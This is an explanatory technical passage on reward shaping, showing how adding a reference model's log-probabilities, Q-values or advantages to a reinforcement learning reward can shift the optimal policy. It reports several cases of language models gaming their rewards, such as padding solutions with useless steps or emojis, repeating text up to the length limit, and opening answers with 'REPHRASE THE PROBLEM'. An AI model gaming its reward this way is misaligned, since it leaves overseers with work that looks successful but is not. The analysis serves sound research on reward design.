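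Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016) compared the two versions in *Sequence Tutor*, an early application. They trained a network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, froze a copy, and then used reinforcement learning to teach another copy some rules of melody. One version added the frozen copy's log-probability to the reward for following the rules, and two others used the full KL penalty. They noted that the first version has a deterministic optimum, which is poorly suited to writing varied music. All three nearly eliminated the original network's worst fault, excessive repetition, which had accounted for 63 per cent of its notes, and listeners preferred all three to the original.

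Listeners did not significantly prefer either KL version to the one without entropy. This is weaker evidence for the simple method than it seems, because Jaques and colleagues generated the melodies by sampling notes with probabilities that rose with the learned Q-values, instead of using the deterministic policy. The sampling restored some of the randomness that the objective had left out.

The analysis of length so far assumes an agent that maximises the sum of scores over the whole episode, which some training methods don't do. On-policy distillation trains a student model on text it has written itself, with a teacher scoring each token. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (Cui, Yan and colleagues, 2026) writes the objective as a reward of log π_teacher plus an entropy bonus, but each update uses only the token's immediate score. This gives the student no incentive to stop early,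 because penalties on later tokens never count against the decision to continue.

One of their students learned to write overlong answers rather than short ones. After training, 99.4 per cent of its responses hit the 8,192-token limit and 38 per cent were severely repetitive, although the teacher almost never wrote that way. When Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's responses by the average score the teacher gave their tokens, relative to the student's own log-probabilities, the highest-ranked group already contained the most overlong and repetitive text. Ignoring, during training, the responses that hit the limit reversed much of the damage.

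### Unequal weights

Nothing forces a designer to give the entropy bonus the same weight as the log-probability. With weight α on the log-probability and λ on the entropy, the derivation above gives

$$\pi^*(a|s)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)^{\alpha/\lambda}\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}$$

where Q again excludes the current step's penalty and the later values use the same two weights. If λ is smaller than α, the exponent α/λ is above 1 and exaggerates the reference's preferences. If λ is larger, the exponent flattens them.

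The log-odds of choosing action A over action B are (0.2 − α log 9)/λ, where λ is the entropy weight. At α = 0.1, the probability of A is 45 per cent when λ is 0.1, 40 per cent when λ is 0.05, and 12 per cent when λ is 0.01, and it approaches zero as λ does. The more probable action switches from A to B as α rises past 0.091, whatever the value of λ. A smaller λ makes the policy favour the more probable action more strongly.

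This arises in practice when someone adds a model's log-probability as a reward to training that already has a KL penalty to the same model. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study the pure case, in which there is no task reward at all. The reward is log π_base for the whole response, and the KL penalty to the base model has weight β. The optimum is

$$\pi^*(y|x)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

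where x is the prompt and y the response. At β = 1 this squares the probabilities, so a choice that the base model splits nine to one becomes 81 to one. As β goes to zero, all the probability moves to the single most likely response. They call this sharpening.

Sharpening can help, because the most likely response may be better than the ones a model usually writes. Ordinary generation often misses that response because finding it is computationally hard. Huang and colleagues tested this by drawing up to 50 responses and keeping the one with the highest log-probability. Across several models and reasoning tasks, this was often more accurate than choosing the most likely token at each step. For one small model on mathematics problems, correct answers also had noticeably higher log-probabilities than incorrect ones. The benefit depends on that correlation, because when the most likely answer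 is a common mistake, sharpening makes the mistake more common.

### The reward implied by a reference model

Whether the reference's preferences agree with the task is easier to analyse after translating its log-probabilities into a reward. Call a policy soft-optimal if it is the best policy for some reward together with an entropy bonus, and call the weight β of that bonus the temperature. Suppose the reference policy π_φ is soft-optimal for a reward r_φ. Its values satisfy

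$$Q_\varphi(s,a)=r_\varphi(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_\varphi(s')],\qquad \pi_\varphi(a|s)=e^{(Q_\varphi(s,a)-V_\varphi(s))/\beta}$$

Taking the logarithm of the second equation and inserting the first gives

$$\beta\log\pi_\varphi(a|s)=r_\varphi(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_\varphi(s')]-V_\varphi(s)$$

The last two terms are a potential difference, with V_φ as the potential. If V_φ is zero where episodes end, they cancel over a trajectory. Adding α log π_φ to the task reward therefore has the same effect on the optimal policy as adding a second objective, (α/β) r_φ, where r_φ is the reward implied by the reference's behaviour.

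Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that every policy has such a reward, provided it gives each action a positive probability. Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of working out an agent's reward from its behaviour. They show that for any choice of the value function v there is exactly one reward that makes the policy soft-optimal with those values:

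$$f(s,a)=\beta\log\bar\pi(a|s)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[v(s')]+v(s)$$

v is free because the policy doesn't fully determine the reward. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because its probabilities in each state add up to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state.

The theorem covers every such policy, including terrible ones, so having an implied reward doesn't show that a policy's implied reward resembles the task reward. Even knowing the reference's behaviour perfectly in one environment doesn't determine the potential. Cao and colleagues prove that observing soft-optimal policies for the same reward under two discount factors, or under sufficiently different transitions, can determine the reward up to a constant, but a reference model usually comes with one policy for one environment. This ambiguity matters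 less when adding log-probabilities, because rewards that differ only by a properly terminated potential lead to the same optimal policy.

In the two-action example, the reference that takes B nine times in ten is soft-optimal at β = 0.1 for a reward in which B is worth 0.22 more than A. Adding its log-probability at α = 0.1 adds that reward in full, which makes B optimal even though A leads by 0.2 in the task reward. The choice of β doesn't affect this result, because the implied reward is proportional to β but is added with weight α/β, so β cancels.

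Suppose instead that the reference learned the right task, so that r_φ equals r, under the same discount factor. The combined reward is then (1 + α/β)r plus a potential difference. Multiplying a reward by a positive constant doesn't change which policy is best, so the greedy optimum (the optimum without an entropy bonus) is the same at every α. In the example, the reference takes A 88 per cent of the time at β = 0.1, and adding its log-probabilities with α = 0.1 increases A's lead from 0.2 to 0.4. In this favourable case, the reference's log-probabilities supply a signal at every step without redirecting the agent.

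If the agent has its own entropy bonus, even this ideal reference changes the optimal policy, though only by making it more deterministic. Multiplying the reward by 1 + α/β has the same effect as dividing the agent's entropy weight by that factor. An agent with entropy weight 0.1 would take A 88 per cent of the time on the task alone and 98 per cent with the added term. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, for fixed transitions and a fixed entropy weight, changing the reward leaves soft-optimal behaviour the same if and only if the change is potential shaping, apart from changes to events of probability zero. With entropy, even a bonus for the wrong action that is smaller than the action gap shifts some probability to that action.

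Between the ideal reference and an unrelated one lie references whose implied reward is roughly right. Write r_φ = r + e, where e is the error. After dividing by 1 + α/β, the combined reward is equivalent to

$$r+\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}\,e$$

The error therefore has a weight below 1, and the earlier bound on the loss should use this error rather than the log-probability itself. A nearly deterministic reference has a small β relative to its reward, so the same α gives its errors more weight.

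The identity also resolves an apparent contradiction between two of the papers. Kwon and colleagues warn that a teacher's log-probability breaks policy invariance, while Li and colleagues call the same quantity a shaped version of the task reward r, with the same optimal policies. Li and colleagues are correct because they use r for the reward that the fine-tuned model implies. Kwon and colleagues mean a task reward that comes from elsewhere, and their warning holds unless that reward happens to agree with the implied one.

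A model that imitates demonstrations well may still imply a reward whose optimal policy is undesirable. In text generation, the implied reward of a whole answer is β log π_φ(y|x) plus a constant for the prompt. The imitating model is optimal for that reward only with an entropy bonus. Without the bonus, the optimal policy always writes the single most likely answer, which may be very short, so a log-probability can produce the length effect even when it is a legitimate shaped reward.

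### References that began from a base model

Many reference models did not learn with a plain entropy bonus. They started from a base model π₀ and trained with a KL penalty to it, so the earlier formula for the KL-regularised optimum applies, and π_φ equals π₀ exp((Q_φ − V_φ)/β). Taking logarithms now gives

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_\varphi(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)}=r_\varphi(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_\varphi(s')]-V_\varphi(s)$$

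For such a reference, the log-ratio to the base model recovers the training reward plus a potential difference. The raw log-probability also contains log π₀, so it reflects what was likely or unlikely under the base model before it learned the task.

In the two-action example, adding the reference's log-probabilities can change the optimal action even when the reference was trained on exactly the right reward. Suppose the base model takes A 10 per cent of the time, and training it on the task with a KL penalty of weight β = 0.1 produces a reference that takes A 45 per cent of the time. The task reward is 0.2 higher for A, but the reference's log-probability is still higher for B, so adding it with a weight above about 1.01 makes B optimal. Adding the log-ratio of the reference to the base model instead keeps A optimal at any positive weight. The log-ratio is 1.51 for A and −0.49 for B, and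 this difference of 2, which is the task's difference of 0.2 divided by β, adds to A's lead.

Li and colleagues subtract the log-probabilities of a halfway checkpoint. This has a similar form but not the same guarantee, because they did not obtain the fine-tuned model by optimising a task reward with a KL penalty to that checkpoint. The difference in log-probabilities corresponds to the difference between two implied rewards, and they interpret this difference as the competence gained in the second half of fine-tuning. The subtraction improved the models, which is evidence that the interpretation was useful there, but the identity alone doesn't show that the difference equals the task reward.

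### When the log-probability is the learner's own

So far the reference has stayed fixed. *Munchausen Reinforcement Learning* (Vieillard, Pietquin and Geist, 2020) instead adds the log-probability of the agent's current policy to the reward, which has a quite different long-run effect.

"Munchausen Reinforcement Learning" starts from an ideal case in which a deterministic optimal policy is known. That policy's log-probability is zero for the actions it takes and minus infinity for all others, so adding it to the reward would guide the agent strongly and still leave the policy optimal. Since the optimal policy is unknown in practice, the paper uses the agent's current estimate of it, π, and keeps updating that estimate. The agent already has an entropy bonus of weight τ, and the added term is mτ log π(a|s), where m is between 0 and 1.

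"Munchausen Reinforcement Learning" adds the log-probability of the agent's own current policy, scaled by mτ, to the reward. Its main theorem shows that this is equivalent to a KL penalty of weight mτ between each policy and the one before it, plus an entropy bonus of weight (1 − m)τ. The penalty slows changes to the policy but doesn't keep it close to any fixed policy. Once the policy stops changing, the KL penalty is zero and only the reduced entropy bonus remains. The paper sets m to 0.9 and τ to 0.03, which gives an entropy weight of 0.003, so the final optimum is close to that of the task itself.

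Suppose the agent in the two-action example starts with a 10 per cent chance of taking A, with m = 1 and τ = 0.1. Each update multiplies the odds of A by e², or about 7.4:

| | Start | After 1 update | After 2 | After 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own previous policy as reference | 10% | 45% | 86% | 98% |
| Fixed reference | 10% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

The first update produces the same policy as the KL-regularised optimum with a fixed reference. After that, the agent stays at 45 per cent indefinitely if the reference is fixed, but continues toward A if the reference moves. In this example, replacing the reference model with the new policy after each round of training has the same effect as the moving reference.

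Because the logarithm is unbounded, a nearly deterministic policy still gives some actions enormous negative scores. Vieillard and colleagues therefore clip τ log π at −1. On 60 Atari video games, adding the term to DQN, a standard method that learns Q-values with a neural network, substantially improved its scores. Adding it to IQN, a stronger method, produced an agent that surpassed Rainbow, previously the best of the comparable agents. These gains show that adding an agent's own log-probabilities to its reward can help it learn, but they don't carry over to a frozen teacher, whose preferences remain in the objective however much the agent improves.

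## What adding a reference model's Q-values does to the optimum

A Q-value looks safer to add than a log-probability, because it measures reward instead of how often the reference takes an action. Suppose that the reference policy μ has the same task reward and discount factor as the agent, and that its Q-values are exact. Then

$$Q^\mu(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^\mu(s')]$$

and adding these Q-values to the task reward with weight α gives

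$$r+\alpha Q^\mu=(1+\alpha)\,r+\alpha\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^\mu(s')]$$

Multiplying the task reward by 1 + α doesn't change the optimal policy, but the other term can. At every step, it gives the agent a bonus for reaching a state from which μ would earn a high return. Potential-based shaping would subtract that bonus when the agent leaves the state, but here the agent keeps it.

### An agent that never finishes

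Suppose an agent has two actions. "Finish" gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode, while "wait" gives no reward and leaves the agent in the same state. With γ = 0.9, the optimal policy is to finish at once. The optimal Q-values are 1 for finishing and 0.9 for waiting, since waiting delays the reward by one step.

If we add these Q-values with weight α, finishing is worth 1 + α. Each wait gives a reward of 0.9α, so waiting forever is worth 0.9α/(1 − 0.9) = 9α.

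| α | Finish at once | Wait forever |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| 0.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 |
| 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 9 |

Above α = 1/8, the agent never finishes and its task return is zero. Waiting a few times and then finishing is worth a weighted average of the two columns, so it is never better than both. The Q-values are exact and rank the two actions correctly, but each one measures the return if the agent acts optimally afterwards. Waiting adds 0.9α to the reward because the agent could finish on the next step. The agent then waits again and receives another 0.9α, without ever getting the reward for finishing. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) applies the same test to rewards on a language model's intermediate steps, comparing actions by their cumulative reward rather than their score on one step.

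The safe range of weights shrinks as the discount factor γ approaches 1. For γ above 1/2, the threshold weight is (1 − γ)/(2γ − 1), which is about 0.01 at γ = 0.99. Without discounting, any positive weight makes waiting forever optimal.

If the task's values are negative, the effect is reversed. Suppose an agent is three steps from a goal, each step gives a reward of −1, and the agent can quit at any time for a reward of −4. Without discounting, it should walk to the goal. The Q-values along the way are −3, −2 and −1, so adding α times each Q-value to the reward makes the total −3 − 6α for walking and −4 − 4α for quitting, and the agent quits when α > 1/2.

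Fixing the episode length doesn't remove the problem, because a Q-value already includes future rewards, and adding one at every step counts a late reward repeatedly. Suppose every episode has two steps, and the agent chooses between a reward of 1 on the first step and a reward of 0.8 on the second. The Q-values over the two steps are 1 and 0 for the early reward, and 0.8 and 0.8 for the late one. Without discounting, the totals are 1 + α and 0.8 + 1.6α, so the late reward gives the higher total once α exceeds 1/3.

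### Subtracting the value of the state

Adding the advantage, Q^μ − V^μ, instead gives

$$r+\alpha A^\mu=(1+\alpha)\,r+\alpha\left(\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V^\mu(s')]-V^\mu(s)\right)$$

The term in brackets is a potential difference, with V^μ as the potential. Since no reward follows the end of an episode, V^μ is zero there and the terminal condition holds. Adding exact advantages to the reward therefore leaves the optimal policy unchanged at any positive weight. In the waiting example, the advantages are 0 for finishing and −0.1 for waiting, so finishing is worth 1 and waiting forever is worth −α.

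Adding a reference model's Q-values to the reward can change the optimal policy, as Kwon and colleagues warn. They extend their warning about log-probabilities to Q-values because both depend on the action, but here too, dependence on the action doesn't explain the change. A Q-value is the sum of V^μ(s), which depends only on the state, and the advantage A^μ(s,a), which depends on the action. Adding the advantage alone doesn't change the optimal policy, so any change must come from V^μ(s).

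We can check this by adding only V* in the waiting example. Both actions then get the same bonus of α. Finishing is worth 1 + α and waiting forever is worth 10α, so the agent never finishes once α exceeds 1/9. With the full Q-values, the threshold rises to 1/8, so the action-dependent part makes the added reward slightly safer.

The reference doesn't have to be good for its advantages to be safe. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that if an agent trains on the exact advantages of any policy μ, with no other reward, its return under policy π is

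$$J_{A^\mu}(\pi)=J(\pi)-J(\mu)$$

where J is the expected task return. The result follows from the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford published in 2002. Since J(μ) is a constant, the advantages preserve the order of all policies, including the suboptimal ones.

Jia and colleagues also constructed a two-step task in which Q-values fail. From the start, the agent goes to state b or state c without any reward. In b it can then earn 1 or 0, and in c it can earn 2/3 or 1/2. The reference μ goes to b but takes the worse action there, and it would take the worse action in c as well. Its Q-values on the first step are therefore 0 for going to b and 1/2 for going to c. If the agent takes the better action on the second step, the totals are:

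| Route | Task return | Sum of Q-values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through b | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Through c | 2/3 | 7/6 | 2/3 |

An agent that trains on the Q-values alone goes to c and loses 1/3. If it also receives the task reward, it still goes to c when the weight on the Q-values exceeds 2. The advantages give the right order, even though the policy they come from, μ, earns zero in this task. Because μ earns zero, the sums of advantages equal the task returns exactly.

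### What breaks the result for advantages

The proof requires exact advantages, but in practice a trained model estimates them. The estimation error stays in the agent's objective, as it did for a log-probability reference whose implied reward was slightly wrong. Here, its weight relative to the task reward is α/(1 + α). The error can change the optimal policy even if it preserves the ranking of the actions. Suppose the estimate is too high by 0.2 for both actions in the waiting example, so that finishing scores 0.2 and waiting scores 0.1. Finishing is now worth 1 + 0.2α and waiting forever is worth α, so the agent never finishes once α exceeds 1.25.

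Jia and colleagues bounded the loss from such errors for an agent that trains on estimated advantages alone. If the estimate has a mean squared error of ε on some set of data and training finds the best policy for it, the loss of task return is at most

$$2H\sqrt{C\varepsilon}$$

where H is the number of steps. C measures how much more often some policy could visit a state and action than the data does. A language model can learn to write text that barely appears in the data, in which case C is huge and a small average error guarantees little.

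An estimated state value used as a potential does not change the optimum, however inaccurate it is, because its errors cancel with the rest of the potential. If a model instead predicts the advantage of each action directly, its errors can change the optimum. Juliani, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping*, used estimated values as potentials for simulated robots. Their training data came from agents with sensors that the learner lacked, which can heavily bias the estimates. They therefore used an estimated upper bound on the optimal values as the potential, and this consistently outperformed training without shaping. Ordinary value estimates did worse as potentials, so accuracy still matters for learning.

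The result also fails when the reference's task differs from the agent's. If the reference's advantages come from a different reward r_μ, adding them adds αr_μ to the agent's objective. A different discount factor leaves a term that doesn't cancel. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.9 can take 1 now or wait one step for 1.2, which is worth 1.08. If the reference has γ = 0.8, the later reward is worth 0.96 under its discounting, so its advantage for waiting is −0.04. Adding that advantage reduces the value of waiting to 1.08 − 0.04α, and above α = 2 the agent takes the smaller reward.

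The last requirement is the terminal condition, which an estimated value can violate. Suppose a designer uses a verifier, a model that estimates whether a written answer is or will be correct, and approximates advantages by the change in its score after each step. Without discounting, these changes add up to the score of the finished answer minus the score at the start. With α = 5, a wrong answer that scores 0.9 gets 5 × 0.9 = 4.5, which is more than the 1 + 5 × 0.6 = 4 for a correct answer that scores 0.6. Both totals are before subtracting 5 times the starting score, which is the same for both answers. Using the true outcome as the score of the finished answer would fix this.

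### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

Designers can also use advantages as rewards without realising it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) examines how this can happen when learning from human preferences. People compare pairs of short trajectory segments, and a model learns a score for each step so that the summed scores predict their choices. Earlier work by Knox and others suggested that people judge a segment by how close its decisions are to optimal. If so, the learned score approximates the optimal advantage, but designers usually treat it as a reward because they assume that people prefer the segment with more reward.

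Knox and colleagues proved that the exact optimal advantage, which is also the reward that shaping with V* produces, can safely replace the task reward. In every state, a best action scores 0 and all other actions score less, so the highest return a policy can earn is 0, which it earns by always taking a best action.

Learned advantages are less safe because comparisons between segments of equal length can't determine whether a constant has been added to every step's score. Adding 1 to every step changes both sums equally and so predicts the same preferences. But if the agent treats the score as a reward, it receives an extra 1 for every additional step. Knox and colleagues predicted that the outcome would depend on the loop with the highest total score, where a loop is a path that returns to its starting state. If that total is positive, the agent does best by circling forever, and if it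 is negative, by ending the episode, even in a task where it should continue.

They tested the prediction on 90 small gridworlds, in 30 of which the best policy never finishes. For each gridworld, a program generated 10, 100 or 1,000 preferences between segments of one or two steps, with or without noise in the choices, for a total of 1,080 runs. Each run compared a policy that took the highest-scoring action in each state with one that maximised the sum of the same learned scores as if they were rewards. Performance differed in only 75 runs, and the loop rule predicted the better policy in 73 of them. In the other two, both policies were nearly optimal.

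When Knox and colleagues shifted the scores so that the best action in each state scored exactly 0, the differences disappeared. They did not recommend this shift in practice, because it can change the optimum if people actually judge by reward. They suggested instead that the comparisons include steps after the end of an episode, each with zero reward. In 30 larger gridworlds, this moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, though not all the way.

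Across 100 gridworlds, a Q-learning agent also learned faster from learned scores based on 100,000 preferences than from the true reward. A program generated all the preferences by judging segments by their advantages, so the experiments show what happens if people judge this way but provide no new evidence that they do. Jia and colleagues later proved that the safe case holds for the advantages of any policy, not just the optimal one.

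### Adding a prover's advantages

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) deliberately added advantages to the reward to train language models to solve mathematics problems. A model writes its solution in steps and gets a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct. A second model, called the prover, supplies the reference values. The advantage of a step is the prover's chance of reaching the correct answer if it takes over after the step, minus its chance if it takes over before the step.

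The prover has to differ from the model in training. A model's own advantages push its training in the same direction as the final reward does, so adding them provides no new information. A very capable prover is also uninformative, because it can solve the problem after almost any step and so its advantages are close to zero. Setlur and colleagues proved a lower bound on the improvement from each update. The bound rises when the prover's advantages vary more across the steps the model might take and falls when they conflict with the model's own advantages, so a weak prover can help a stronger model.

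To estimate advantages, they trained a verifier with 9 billion parameters on more than 300,000 partial solutions, completing each one about 20 times to estimate its chance of success. They then trained Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters on MATH, a set of competition problems. They chose weights of α = 5 for the smaller model and α = 3 for the larger one using a validation set. Accuracy rose by 11 and 15 percentage points over the starting models, about 7 points more than with training on the final reward alone. The smaller model matched the accuracy of final-reward training in about a sixth of the steps. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models, although each model overtook it within a few updates.

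These gains don't show that adding exact advantages as rewards would help as much, because Setlur and colleagues did not sum the advantages over the episode. Their method changes the probability of each step according to

$$Q^\pi(s,a)+\alpha A^\mu(s,a)$$

where π is the model in training. The first term includes everything that follows the step, but the second includes only the prover's advantage for that one step. If the advantages were ordinary rewards, later ones would count too, and the expression would become (1 + α)Q^π(s,a) − αV^μ(s). The last part is the same for every action, so exact advantages would favour the same steps as the final reward alone. Counting each advantage only at its own step lets the prover change the direction of training. This can help a model that rarely succeeds, but the proof of policy invariance no longer applies.

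In the two-step task of Jia and colleagues, the rule used by Setlur and colleagues can favour the wrong first step. Suppose the model already acts optimally in b and c. Going to b then scores 1 and going to c scores 2/3 + α/2, so training favours c once α exceeds 2/3, even though the advantages are exact. Treating the same advantages as ordinary rewards would favour b at any weight. The reference's advantages favour the worse first step in this task, and this kind of conflict lowers the bound on improvement. Jia and colleagues presented their error bound as a guarantee for the method of Setlur and colleagues, but it covers only advantages that the agent sums as rewards.

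Setlur and colleagues also tried the prover's Q-values in place of its advantages. The model learned to begin its answers with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", and training did not recover. As in the waiting example, a useless step earns a reward when the prover could still solve the problem afterwards. But in their method, Q-values and advantages differ only by V^μ(s), which is the same for every action in a state, so the choice between them would make no difference if training could compare all the actions. Setlur and colleagues attributed the failure to noisier updates from sampling only some of the actions.

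### Summing the scores of written steps

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) provides a closer parallel to the waiting example. Gao, Xu and colleagues trained a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, by labelling a step as correct if any of eight completions from that point reached the right answer. Its scores are therefore high wherever success is still possible, so they resemble values. During reinforcement learning, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters received the sum of these scores as well as a reward for a correct answer.

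The model learned to pad its solutions with useless steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. In one solution, such steps scored only 0.12 to 0.20 each, but the total return was about 146. Accuracy on MATH was 24.9 per cent before training, 30.6 per cent after training on correct answers alone, and 11.2 per cent after the first pass through the data with the summed scores.

Gao and colleagues then replaced each score with the difference between it and the next step's score. These differences add up to the first step's score, so padding doesn't increase the total. Accuracy recovered to 30.7 per cent. This is not quite potential-based shaping, because the total still includes the first step's score, which depends on what the model writes. Limiting high scores before taking the differences raised accuracy to 31.4 per cent.

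*Stop Summation* (2025) also traces failures to adding up step scores, which led a model to write more "thinking" steps and fewer steps that solved the problem. It proposes using the lowest step score in a solution instead of the sum. The scores themselves still contained errors, and some models learned to write meaningless text that the process reward model rated highly. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes the same failure with a newer process reward model trained on labelled steps, where the language model learned to give empty or nonsensical answers. A process reward model trained without labels delayed the problem but did not prevent it.

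Some designers penalize padding. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) subtracts 0.3 from the reward when a solution repeats its reasoning without reaching the right answer, because models often repeat early steps that earn partial credit. This penalty only deters repetition it can detect, whereas subtracting the value of each state removes the incentive for all repetition.

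But subtraction doesn't correct a poor estimate. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) reports a run in which a model learned Q-values from 10,000 attempts at a task, then supplied them as rewards. After 400 training steps, the agent's success rate began to fall, from 82 to 70 per cent, while its reward on validation tasks kept rising. Training several reward models on different parts of the data didn't reveal the problem, because their scores all rose together.

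## Experiments in small environments with advice about actions

In *Principled Methods for Advising Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan (2003) extended potential-based shaping to advice about actions by letting the potential Φ(s,a) depend on the action as well as the state. They proposed two ways to turn this potential into an added reward, called look-ahead and look-back advice. Later researchers tested both methods and several successors, mostly in gridworlds and simple control tasks. The best behaviour in these small environments is known in advance, so an experimenter can tell whether an agent is learning slowly or learning the wrong behaviour.

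### Look-ahead advice and the starting table

Look-ahead advice adds the reward

$$F=\gamma\Phi(s',a')-\Phi(s,a)$$

where a′ is the action the agent takes next. The terms still cancel along a trajectory, but they leave −Φ(s,a) for the first action, and the agent does choose that action. For any fixed later behaviour,

$$Q'(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\Phi(s,a)$$

Suppose that in the earlier choice between A, worth 1.0, and B, worth 0.8, the potential after the choice is zero and the advice correctly favours A, with Φ(A) = 0.5 and Φ(B) = 0. The totals are then 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5 for A and 0.8 for B, so an agent that picks the higher total takes B even though the advice favours A. Choosing the action with the highest Q′ + Φ fixes this, because adding Φ back restores the original values of 1.0 and 0.8.

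If the agent adds the advice back, it may seem that the advice does nothing. In fact it sets the starting point. Consider Sarsa, a learning rule like Q-learning that updates its table using the next action actually taken. Write U for Q′ + Φ and η for the learning rate. Collecting the terms in the Sarsa update gives

$$U(s,a)\leftarrow U(s,a)+\eta\left[r+\gamma U(s',a')-U(s,a)\right]$$

This is the ordinary update without advice, except that U starts at Φ if Q′ starts at zero. A designer who stores Q-values in a table could drop the added reward, initialize the table with the advice and get the same agent.

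*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a 2003 research note by Wiewiora, proves the equivalence by induction for potentials on states. If a learner with shaped rewards and a learner whose initial Q-values are raised by the potential have made the same changes to their Q-values so far, the next experience gives both the same error, and so the same change. They also act alike if their action probabilities depend only on the differences between Q-values in a state, as they do under greedy, ε-greedy (take the best-looking action, but a random one with probability ε) and softmax rules. For tasks with discrete states, Wiewiora recommended initialising the Q-table instead of shaping the reward.

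This suggests that a reference model's scores are safer as starting values in the agent's table than as part of the reward. The reference takes B nine times in ten, and adding its log-probabilities to the reward with α = 0.1 makes B optimal permanently. Using the same scaled log-probabilities as starting values gives A −0.23 and B −0.01, so the agent begins with B, but learning gradually replaces these values. With a learning rate of 0.5, three tries of A raise its value to 0.85, which is higher than B's value can ever get, and the agent prefers A from then on.

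But the agent has to try A first, and low starting values discourage that. B's entry rises as soon as the agent takes B, so only random exploration will lead to A. If we add 2 to both potentials, the entries start at 1.77 and 1.99, both too high. Each result then lowers the entry for the action taken, and the agent switches to the other action. Wiewiora cites earlier work on tasks with a goal, where the time before an agent first finds the goal can grow exponentially with the number of states and actions if the starting values are below the optimal ones. With optimistic values and deterministic transitions, it grows only polynomially. A designer who uses log-probabilities this way in a task with positive rewards would therefore do well to shift them upwards.

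### Look-back advice

Look-back advice compares the current action with the previous one:

$$F=\Phi(s_t,a_t)-\gamma^{-1}\Phi(s_{t-1},a_{t-1})$$

The shaping reward adds an action's potential when the agent takes the action, then subtracts that potential, divided by the discount factor, on the next step. From any step onward, the discounted shaping rewards cancel except for the subtraction for the previous action. The agent can no longer change that action, so it can compare its current actions by Q′ without a correction.

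This approach has two drawbacks. The reward for an action now depends on how the agent arrived in the state, which makes the learning signal noisier. Also, when an episode ends, the potential added for the last action is never subtracted unless the designer adds a final correction. In the one-step choice, wrong advice with Φ(B) = 0.5 would then give B a total of 1.3 against 1.0 for A. This is the same terminal condition as before, but it is easy to overlook in this form.

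### Learning a potential from arbitrary advice

Potentials on actions still don't let a designer directly specify an action's reward. *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice* (Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of an expert who wants to encourage the same action in two states and sets its potential to 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other, the undiscounted look-ahead reward is 1 − 1 = 0, so the encouragement disappears.

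They started from the reward the expert wants, ψ(s,a), and looked for a potential that would produce it. Setting γΦ(s′,a′) − Φ(s,a) equal to ψ(s,a) and rearranging gives

$$\Phi(s,a)=-\psi(s,a)+\gamma\Phi(s',a')$$

This is a Bellman equation with −ψ as the reward, so an agent can learn Φ the same way it learns Q-values. The method, called dynamic potential-based advice (DPBA), keeps a second table for Φ, updates it at every step and uses its successive entries to compute the look-ahead reward. Harutyunyan and colleagues showed that once Φ has converged for a fixed policy, the added reward equals ψ on average. They also argued that the only bias left in the Q-values was the initial potential Φ₀. They concluded that if the second table starts at zero, the agent can act greedily on its shaped Q-values and the optimal policy stays the same.

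They tested this with γ = 0.99 in the 20 by 20 grid described earlier, with the same advice to move right or down. When they added the advice directly to the reward, the agent got worse over the 100 episodes as it discovered a cycle of positive reward. This is expected, because stepping right and left forever has a discounted return of about 50, while the shortest route to the goal has a return of about 32, including the reward of 1 for arriving. With DPBA, the agent learned considerably faster than without advice.

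The second task was cart-pole, in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced on it. The advice was a reward of 0.1 for pushing in the direction the pole was leaning. The table gives the number of steps the pole stayed up, out of a possible 10,000, averaged over the last tenth of training and over 50 runs.

| Method | Each at its best γ | All at γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 5,115 | 5,115 |
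| Advice added directly | 9,511 | 6,357 |
| State potential from the pole's angle | 9,860 | 3,745 |
| DPBA | 9,982 | 8,662 |

Adding the advice directly to the reward worked fairly well in cart-pole because looping does no harm when the aim is to keep the episode going. It still changes the optimal policy, as Harutyunyan and colleagues pointed out, because a perfectly upright pole earns no bonus. A good score in cart-pole is therefore weak evidence that the optimal policy is unchanged. Both experiments also used only helpful advice, which an agent can follow for a long time before any change in the optimal policy becomes noticeable.

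### The error in DPBA

Behboudian and colleagues found that the proof had summed the shaping terms from the first step of learning and applied the result to every step. From step t onward, the terms add up to −Φ_t(s,a), which depends on the current potential rather than the initial one. Setting the initial potentials to zero therefore removes the bias only for the first state and action the agent visits.

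The two claims made for DPBA also conflict with each other. Once Φ has converged, −Φ(s,a) is the Q-value of the advice, meaning the total advice the agent can expect after taking a in s. The shaped Q-value is then the task's Q-value plus the advice's, which is what the agent would learn from r + ψ. So if DPBA reproduces arbitrary advice faithfully, it also changes the optimal policy whenever adding that advice directly to the reward would.

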